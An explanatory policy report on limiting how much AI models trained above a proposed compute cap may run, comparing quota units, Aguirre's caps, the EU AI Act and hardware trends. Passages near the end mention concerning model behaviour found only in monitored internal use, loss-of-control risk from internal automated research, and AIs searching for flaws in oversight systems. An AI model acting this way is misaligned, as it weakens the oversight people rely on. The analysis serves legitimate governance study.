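# Limits on Running AI Models Trained Above a Compute Cap

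## What is a training cap, and why would models above it stay in service?

A training cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI have based proposals on such a rule because developers can estimate the computation before training starts and outsiders can check it. A cap applies only to models trained after it takes effect. By then, many models trained with more computation than the cap allows will already exist, and people will rely on them for many kinds of work. A government could order these models withdrawn, leave them alone, or let them stay in service under a deployment quota, which limits how much anyone may run them. The quota might be set by number of copies, computing power or volume of use.

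### Training a model and running it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model large amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats these steps for weeks or months. Post-training usually follows, adjusting the same weights further so that the model follows instructions or solves problems more reliably.

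After training, the weights stop changing. The developer can copy them to as many machines as it has, and each copy answers questions. Running a finished model is called inference, and one running copy that works on one stream of tasks is called an instance. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. It produces an answer one token at a time, and each token requires another round of arithmetic with the weights.

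Engineers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, which is called an order of magnitude.

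Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses 10¹² FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer then takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about one second of work for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If the developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model, training took as much compute as a hundred billion such answers. But the developer trains the model only once, and each further answer takes just another 10¹⁵ FLOP, however many customers there are. A cap on training compute therefore doesn't limit the use that follows, which can go on for years and grow as fast as the developer can find chips.

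### Why a cap catches models that already exist

The most detailed public text of such a cap is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely, potentially for decades.

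Article IV of the draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the site. Developers could train below 10²² FLOP without approval. The draft counts operations either as the chips perform them or as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower their count by using less precise arithmetic.

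By 2025, many models already exceeded that cap. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate as of September 2025. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP the draft would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about four times the cap and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five times, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025.

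The table lists these amounts, and its last column converts each total into time on sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their top speed. The other times are scaled proportionally from these.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap | Time on 16 H100s |
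|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed above this | 10²² | 1/100 | 7.3 days |
| Limit on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 1/10 | 73 days |
| The cap | 10²⁴ | 1 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 1,000 years |

A hundred thousand H100s at the same rate would finish the training run in the last row in about two months. The figures for particular models are all estimates, since developers seldom publish their totals. A government that wanted to list every model above the cap would have to start with the developers' own records.

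*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI put the cap so far below the training runs companies had already done. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can tell what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. Training compute is a rough substitute that a regulator can limit in advance. Nobody knows how much of it would suffice for a superintelligence, so MIRI sets the cap low. Training methods also improve. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If that trend holds, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of the agreement would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025,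 roughly the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

A cap set above the largest existing model would leave no existing models above it, but it would let developers train new models at the same scale with better methods. Those models would probably surpass anything now in service, so a cautious cap nearly always falls below some existing models.

### Three ways to treat the models above the line

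The strictest option is for developers to switch off every copy of a model above the cap and lock away or delete its weights. Arms control treaties offer precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow to each phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both as examples of limits set below what states already had, though they do not ask for models to be scrapped.

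One obstacle is that some developers have published their models' weights, including those of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Anyone may have downloaded them, and Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people from using such models. If only the developer has the weights, a government could order it to shut the service down. But everyone who uses the service would lose it, and states are reluctant to sign a treaty that requires this.

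At the other extreme, a treaty could stop new training above the cap and place no limits on existing models. Users would lose nothing, and inspectors would have much less work. This is reasonable if existing models are safe no matter how many copies run or what those copies do. Even when existing models were trained with five hundred times the permitted computation, there is some reason to treat them more leniently than new ones, because people have already used and tested them. But that testing gives limited reassurance, since MIRI itself lists poor tests among the reasons it is hard to know how capable existing models are.

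A deployment quota is a middle course between these two. A model trained above the cap stays in service as a retained model (in legal terms, it is grandfathered), but only up to a set amount of use. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has made a related proposal that pairs a cap on training with a cap on the speed at which a model runs. A quota keeps some of the benefit of retained models and removes some of the danger, but unlike the other two options, it requires measuring how much each one runs.

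### What the MIRI draft would allow existing models to do

Of the possible approaches, the draft is closest to leaving existing models unrestricted. MIRI explicitly says people could keep using models created before the agreement, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also train these models further, but the draft counts any such training as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. That limit is a fortieth of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, a five-thousandth of that used for Grok 4. Article IV applies the limit to each run separately and sets no total for repeated runs on the same model, but each run above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' approval.

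The conditions on use apply to the chips. Article V would move every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents into a facility that its government has declared to the coalition's technical body. H100-equivalents express the speed of different chips as a number of H100s so that inspectors can add them up. Article VII would then subject the chips to continuous on-site checks to catch forbidden training. The methods might include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared workloads (the identifiable jobs running on the chips). An operator who passed the checks could run an old model as much as its chips allowed.

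Several provisions would nonetheless restrict inference as a side effect. The technical body could limit the speed of chips, or the bandwidth of the links between them, because training a model takes far more traffic between chips than running one. A cluster with low-bandwidth links can do inference but not large-scale training. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Article VI would also let the coalition's governing council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no state could stockpile them and then break out of the agreement. Any of these measures would limit total inference worldwide, but none would limit how much of it could go to a model above the cap. Articles IV to VII contain no limit on copies, tokens or FLOP for any particular model.

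Scher and colleagues justify this leniency by the benefits of existing models. They call their agreement relatively permissive and say it tries to preserve the safe use of those models without the risks of further advances. They see legitimate reasons to keep services such as ChatGPT running. Letting states keep using AI chips under supervision would also give them a reason to join.

The reason for keeping these models in service depends on a judgement about how dangerous they are. Scher and colleagues write that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. Once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, they argue, governments must control inference as well as training, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures" than the draft contains. The same applies,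 they argue, to a model that could automate a large part of AI research, since it could find methods that make up for the shortage of computation. They think detecting the training of a new model is much easier than making sure that an old one is not doing dangerous work, and they do not know how hard the latter would be.

Timing weakens the judgement further. Companies would go on adding to the list of retained models until the day the agreement took force. A treaty signed in 2027 would grandfather the models of 2027, and an assessment made in August 2025 is very weak evidence about those models. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it had already noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that there was anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up research inside the companies. A longer delay would strengthen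 the case for either putting a quota on retained models or withdrawing them.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding international cap on training compute was in force at the start of December 2026, so the question of keeping models above a cap in service arose only in proposals. Two of the leading AI companies had published their proposals on 30 November.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for American legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a deliberate pacing of the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also repeats his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". For pacing the most advanced models, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that he considers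 a limit on the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but prefers a ban on training and deploying models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to keep people in control while the company keeps building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety measures improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

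Neither proposal limits how much existing models can run. Amodei's comes closer, because a regulator with power over deployment could presumably take an unsafe model out of service, but that wouldn't limit how much the remaining models run. His speed limits, like the fourteen-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself, only temporarily restrict using a new model to build its successor. OpenAI's thresholds concern how capable models become, as does the stricter bill proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. That bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

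## What would a limit on running a model count?

A government that wanted to limit how much a retained model runs would first have to choose what to count. It could count the instances running at once, the FLOP they use over a month or a year, or the FLOP/s devoted to them. It could also count tokens or users, or limit the speed of each instance. An operator can run the same model on the same chips in very different ways, so a change that multiplies one of these numbers may leave another unchanged.

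### Six units and what they leave out

A limit on concurrent instances is closest to what people usually mean by a number of copies, but it doesn't account for the size of the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that nearly two billion AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) could soon exist. That figure is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models. The same chips could run far fewer instances of a large model, so a limit on instances would need to specify the model to be meaningful.

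The count also leaves out how fast each instance works, which a government could limit separately in tokens per second. A speed limit would stop a model from working hundreds of times faster than people do, but it would not restrict total use, because the operator could run more instances at the legal speed. In *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) estimated the trade-off between speed and number of instances for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He assumed a model with ten trillion parameters (weights) and a thousand inference chips of a kind he projected for 2027, with the combined computing speed of 100,000 H100s. Those chips, he calculated, could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens a second. Switching from the slower speed to the faster one divides the number of instances by 440 and the total output of tokens by about 15, while the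 chips' rated speed stays the same.

Counting total inference FLOP over a period has the advantage of using the same unit as the training cap. A larger model needs more arithmetic per token, so it uses up the allowance faster, and the rule needs no separate figure for each model. But a total does not limit when the computation happens, so with an annual allowance an operator could leave a model idle for eleven months and run it at twelve times the year's average rate in the last month.

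Nobody can save unused FLOP/s for later, so a limit in FLOP/s closes that gap. Inspectors can also get an upper bound on the rate by counting chips. But chips rarely run at top speed during inference, so the rule would have to state whether it limits their maximum speed or their actual speed.

AI companies already meter tokens, because they charge many customers by the token. The count doesn't depend on which chip runs the model. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model and is usually worth more. Models also split text differently, so one may use more tokens than another for the same page. A token limit would therefore need a separate figure for each retained model.

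Users are the easiest unit to explain, but the least informative about how much a model is used. Dean estimated that an OpenAI employee with early access to the company's models in 2024 might have used about 800,000 tokens a day. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions might use 10,000. A business account that runs thousands of agents can count as one user.

### Users in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already includes the number of users among the factors for judging how dangerous a model could be. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the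 number of users.

Five of the seven criteria describe the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. The other two concern its reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for this.

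Designation requires the provider to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It doesn't limit use, so a provider that passes 10,000 business users may go on to serve a million. The annex is still a precedent for a quota, because European legislators accepted that wide use can make a model riskier at a given amount of training compute. Counting registered users works less well for models with published weights, since people who download the weights and run them on their own machines don't have to register with anyone.

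### Aguirre's double cap

Anthony Aguirre's proposal, which pairs a training cap with a speed cap, is much more exact about computation. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, would have every country that hosts AI systems set two hard limits. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any output of a model, and no system could produce outputs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre treats both numbers as starting values that governments could adjust. Companies would have to report their figures for models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and chips could enforce the rules by running only under metered licences.

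Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and his limits apply to all models, old and new. He would prohibit anything above either limit until governments agreed internationally to lift the prohibition. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it would not have prohibited any model in the earlier table. His limits are therefore not a quota on retained models, though a quota could use his limit on speed.

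Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what the limits count. Aguirre starts from the "compute causal graph" of an output, which contains every computation whose result, if it had been different, could have changed that output. The graph takes in the work of running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model wrote some of the input, the graph also takes in the computation behind that text, and so on backwards until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. Two quantities follow from the graph:

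- Output Compute is the total FLOP in the graph of one output, including the training of every model involved. (For a distilled model, that includes the training of the larger model it learned from.)
- Inference Compute Rate is the growth of Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and now writes 50 tokens a second, using 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each, adds to its Output Compute at a rate of 10¹³ FLOP/s. Training compute doesn't affect this rate because it is included in the total both before and after each token. At that rate, the instance would need almost three million years for its Output Compute to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A system running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would get there in about 104 days. The limit on the total therefore restricts inference only when an enormous amount of computation goes into a single result.

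### One system or a million?

Suppose a company runs twenty million unrelated conversations on one cluster, each at 10¹³ FLOP/s. The company would break the law if the whole cluster counted as one system, since it would run at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, twice the limit, but not if each conversation counted as a separate system, since each would be ten million times below the limit.

Aguirre's definition suggests that a cluster serving a million customers runs a million systems. One customer's conversation doesn't change the answers in another's, so their computations belong to separate causal graphs. His chapter likewise describes an AI system as connected neural networks and other software, and unrelated conversations are not connected. But the appendix also approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a model running at a steady rate as the total speed of the cluster. This works if the whole cluster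 is producing one output, but it overstates the rate a millionfold if the cluster is serving a million customers.

Under the definition, regulators should also assume a connection wherever a physical path for one exists, unless there is clear reason to believe otherwise. Conversations that share a chip have such a path. The number of requests a chip handles together can even change how it rounds its sums, and so occasionally change a word in the output. An operator would have to persuade the regulator that such effects don't count and that no information passes between conversations through shared memory or files.

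To limit total use, a quota on a retained model would have to add up the FLOP/s of every cluster that runs the model, whoever owns it. If the limit applied to each cluster separately, a company could double its use by building a second cluster. If it applied to each conversation separately, ordinary chat services would face no limit, although a large group of agents working on one task still would.

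### How many instances fit under 10²⁰ FLOP/s?

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, an instance uses 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support at most 10 million instances. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 100,000 H100s.

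Reaching 10 million would require every chip to be fully busy all the time. If the limit applies to the rated speed of the chips and they do useful arithmetic only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, the figure falls to between 1 and 3 million. The table converts the same 100,000 chips into the other units.

| | Fully busy | 30% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances at 50 tokens a second | 10 million | 3 million | 1 million |
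| Tokens per day | 43 trillion | 13 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| FLOP performed in a year | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Users at 800,000 tokens a day | 54 million | 16 million | 5.4 million |
| Users at 10,000 tokens a day | 4.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 430 million |

The size of the model affects the result most. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, lists the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. With 17 billion active parameters, about 60 million instances would fit under the limit. With Dean's ten-trillion-parameter model, the number would be 100,000. The illustrative 10¹² FLOP per token used earlier to compare training with use corresponds to a model with five times as many active parameters as the one assumed here.

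The figure of two operations per parameter agrees with a rule of thumb that Dean uses for training, which is six operations per parameter per token, with about a third going on the same forward calculation that inference needs. The two-operation figure leaves out the extra arithmetic of looking back over a long text. Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 offer a rough check on the whole figure. He estimates that the company served about two trillion tokens a day on 75,000 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation, or about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. This is weak support because he assumed the utilisation, but he did compare his total with Sam Altman's public statement that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day.

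Fifty tokens a second is a modest speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe software that reached up to 500 tokens a second per user on a single server of B200s, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. At that speed, a tenth as many instances would fit. The most certain number in the conversion is the H100's speed, which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* give as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the least certain. Dean assumes 10 per cent for a public chat service, and 30 per cent is a guess, set below the 40 per cent or so he assumes for training, where the chips have steadier work.

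A limit of 100,000 H100s is small by 2026 standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the limit is about 0.6 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. If a cluster counts as one system, that site could run at only about a seventh of its capacity.

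### Batching and low-precision arithmetic

A chip usually loads a model's weights once and processes many people's requests together, which engineers call batching. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that batching gets the most tokens out of each chip, because the chip's arithmetic on large tables of numbers benefits from handling many requests at once. Because one loaded set of weights may serve hundreds of instances, or streams of work, a rule that limited "copies" would have to distinguish the two.

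Hardware with the same rated FLOP/s can run very different numbers of instances and produce very different numbers of tokens. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips served 1,536 requests at once and produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user, in a result that the industry body MLCommons published in November 2026. With only five requests, the same class of machine produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. The busier setting had about 300 times as many instances and produced 61 times as many tokens. Such heavy batching causes delays, and one request in ten in the busier setting waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

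Lower-precision arithmetic changes the FLOP/s figure instead. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, with a small loss of accuracy. The H100's speed doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s could mean 100,000 H100s or 50,000, depending on the precision. MIRI's draft avoids this ambiguity by counting 16-bit equivalents. Aguirre leaves the details to a future technical standard, and his own conversion shows why one would be necessary. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic, but Dean puts a B200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16 bits, so the limit would equal 400 B200s. A hundred would be enough only in 4-bit arithmetic, if speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

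### Stored context, helper agents and hidden reasoning

When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token and can keep them in the chip's memory. Agents rely on these stored results because they go back over everything they have read and done at each step of a task. In the typical workload that Epoch AI uses to compare chips, an agent's request includes 262,000 stored tokens and about 1,000 new ones. A quota that counted every token the model reads would count about 263 times as many tokens for that request as one that counted only new tokens.

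The FLOP count depends on whether the results of earlier processing are still in memory. Processing 1,000 tokens on the model assumed above takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a fifth of a second on an H100 at full speed. If the chip has discarded the stored results to make room for other users, it has to process all 262,000 tokens again, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 52 seconds. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) describes chips doing this repeated work as fully used but unproductive. WEKA sells storage systems that reduce the problem, so its measurements need some caution. In its test with the cloud company Nebius, which Nexithon Technologies reports, 60 per cent of the work of reading input was repetition when there was no extra storage. Adding a shared store raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times. Avoiding the repetition would let an operator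 produce more tokens under a quota on FLOP performed, but not under a quota on tokens.

Agents that start other agents are a problem mainly for limits on the number of users or on speed. One customer can start an agent that divides its task among a hundred helpers, each within the speed limit, and still count as one user. The instance count would be 101 if the operator logs the helpers separately. Aguirre's definition handles this case well because it counts the whole group as one system, running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The helpers' results feed into the final answer, so their computation is part of the answer's causal graph. Reaching his limit would take about ten million individual agents like these working on one task.

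Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and users often see only the answer. Dean assumes eight tokens of reasoning for each token of answer in OpenAI's internal use. At that ratio, a quota on visible text would miss eight-ninths of what the model wrote. A quota that included hidden reasoning would allow fewer finished tasks as reasoning grew longer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed the listed prices of 3,208 models and found that reasoning models raised the number of tokens used per task faster than the price of a token fell, so customers stopped paying less for a completed task. The operator's logs contain the hidden tokens, but nobody outside the company can count them from the answers.

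### Why a fixed FLOP/s limit would loosen

Another weakness of limiting the rated speed of chips is that newer chips do more inference for each FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li compared all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to a year later. Their capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6, but their 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of only 2.6. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies had sold.

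The figure for agents comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) had introduced nine days earlier in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in the agent workload described above, with its 262,000 stored tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* explains that arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads a prompt, whereas memory speed limits how fast it writes. Besides arithmetic speed, the index therefore accounts for how much memory a chip has, how quickly it can move data to and from that memory and other chips, and whether it can use low-precision arithmetic.

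Nvidia's GB300, a chip two generations after the H100's first release, shows how far apart the measures can be. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that it can do about 25 times as much of this work as an H100 with only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Under a limit set at the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, an operator could replace them with 40,000 GB300s and run ten times as many agents. Even chips with identical arithmetic differ: the GB300 in linked groups of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of its sister chip in groups of eight. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a gain of similar size from a benchmark that counts how many active agents a system can support. (Hopper is the H100's generation.)

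Averaged over all chips, the loosening is slower. Each FLOP/s carried about 1.8 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year before (4.6 divided by 2.6). Epoch AI expects a slowdown, because the change from the H100's generation to the GB300's was unusually large, and it models the next Nvidia platform as having only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The index also measures potential output and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. This shortfall would make the trend wrong only if older chips fell short by a different proportion.

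A limit on operations performed would largely avoid the problem. A retained model needs about the same number of operations to generate a token on any chip, so faster memory reduces the time chips spend idle but not the FLOP needed per token. Inspectors would have to measure the operations performed, because counting chips would no longer be enough.

Better software would let operators get more from the same allowance under almost any unit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that, for leading models, the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. That figure already includes better hardware, so it shouldn't be multiplied by Epoch AI's. Part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same task with less computation, which doesn't help the owner of a retained model. More efficient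 ways of running the retained model do help, and a quota would give companies a strong reason to look for them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that an ordinary chip shortage will have the same effect.

Regulators could write the limit in units of inference capacity, such as GB300-equivalents on Epoch AI's index, so that newer chips would use up more of the allowance. But a chip's rating would depend on the workload chosen for the index. A chip with plenty of memory scores well on agents with long histories but may gain much less on short chats, so the limit would be tighter in practice for a company that ran mainly chats. Regulators could instead keep the limit in FLOP/s and lower it regularly, as Aguirre would let an international agency do to compensate for better algorithms. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, a regulator would have had to cut the limit by more than two-fifths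 to keep the capacity for running agents constant.

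## Would running fewer copies of a powerful model make it safer?

Counting how much a retained model is used is worthwhile only if less use means less harm. For some dangers, harm falls roughly in proportion to use. For others, a single copy is enough to do the damage, so cutting a million instances to a hundred thousand would change very little.

### Dangers that need one copy, and dangers that need many

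Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one correct set of instructions, which a model could write in a few thousand tokens. Any quota that keeps the service open would allow that answer. A smaller service would have fewer customers, and perhaps fewer who want such help, but the most determined would probably still get access. The protection comes from training the model to refuse and from the filters around it, and their effectiveness doesn't depend on the number of copies.

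A quota does little about stolen weights either. A thief needs to copy the file only once to run the model on chips that no inspector knows about. A hundred fully used H100s could run about 10,000 instances of the model assumed earlier, which has 100 billion active parameters. A quota might reduce the number of data centres that hold the weights, but security matters far more than the number of copies running. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is safe, because a system in service is very hard to withdraw and people will be tempted to leak or steal it. Retained models already carry these risks because they have already been built.

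Other dangers grow with the number of copies running. More copies doing AI research can try more ideas at once, which might bring superintelligence sooner, although the gains probably shrink as the copies compete for chips to run experiments. Many copies can also divide the work of searching software for weaknesses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of one proposed international regime for AI, considers a state that breaks the rules and uses millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the systems meant to catch it. The critique proposes guardrails on AIs worldwide that block such searches, rather than a limit on how many AIs run.

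Mass persuasion takes little computing. A copy of a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million a day, enough for 2,160 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. Reaching 100 million people in one day would take about 46,000 copies, running on roughly 460 fully used H100s. Under a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100s, one such campaign would use about half a per cent of the allowance. A quota would have to be extremely tight to prevent it, and a rule about who may use the model, and for what, would probably be more effective.

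Job losses follow volume most directly, because they depend on how much work the models finish.

| Danger | What it depends on | Effect of running a tenth as many instances |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | A single request that gets past the safeguards | Very small |
| Stolen weights | A single theft | Very small, since the thief ignores the quota |
| Automated AI research | Instances, and chips for their experiments | Slower research, probably by less than a factor of ten |
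| Coordinated action by agents | How many agents can reach one another | Possibly more than tenfold, if agents build on each other's work |
| Cyberattacks | Amount of searching | Up to ten times fewer attempts |
| Mass persuasion | Number of conversations | Up to ten times fewer conversations |
| Job displacement | Amount of work finished | Up to ten times less, unless other models take over |

### The argument for a quota, premise by premise

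Someone who wants a quota, rather than unrestricted use or withdrawal, has to believe all of the following:

1. A retained model can do serious harm in ordinary service, and testing hasn't ruled this out.
2. The expected harm rises with the amount the model runs.
3. A quota would cut the harmful running along with the rest.
4. Models outside the quota would not do the same harm instead.
5. At some level of use between zero and no limit, the benefits exceed the harm by the widest margin.

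There is good evidence that testing before deployment can miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. It argues that control should rely mainly on deploying models in stages and monitoring them as they run.

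The third premise is much weaker. A company with too small an allowance would drop its least valuable uses first, so it would cut cheap chat and probably keep its own AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies may reduce outside use of their best models anyway, to keep a competitive lead. They fear that automated research inside a company could lead to a loss of control, or let the company build up power without outsiders noticing. A single limit on total use could push companies further towards internal use.

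The fourth premise fails for work that a smaller model can do just as well. The quota doesn't cover models trained below the cap, so an operator could move routine customer service or simple persuasion to one of them.

The fifth premise requires more than it seems to. Suppose each instance produces a daily benefit *b* and a daily expected harm *h*, so that *N* instances are worth *N*(*b* − *h*) a day. If *b* is larger, every extra instance helps and a quota only reduces the total value. If *h* is larger, the best number of instances is zero. A quota above zero makes sense only if *b* falls as use grows (because the most valuable work comes first), *h* rises as use grows (because instances do more harm together), or nobody knows which is larger and people want to find out while the stakes are small.

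To be 95 per cent confident that a serious failure happens less than once in a million instance-days (one instance running for one day), a tester needs about three million instance-days without a failure. That would take more than eight years with a thousand test instances, but a month with a service limited to 100,000 instances.

### A one-in-a-million chance of failure

Suppose, for illustration, that each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any day, and that instances fail independently. The chance that *N* instances all get through the day without a serious failure is 0.999999ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999ᴺ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*N*/1,000,000).

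| Instances | Expected failures a day | At least one in a day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

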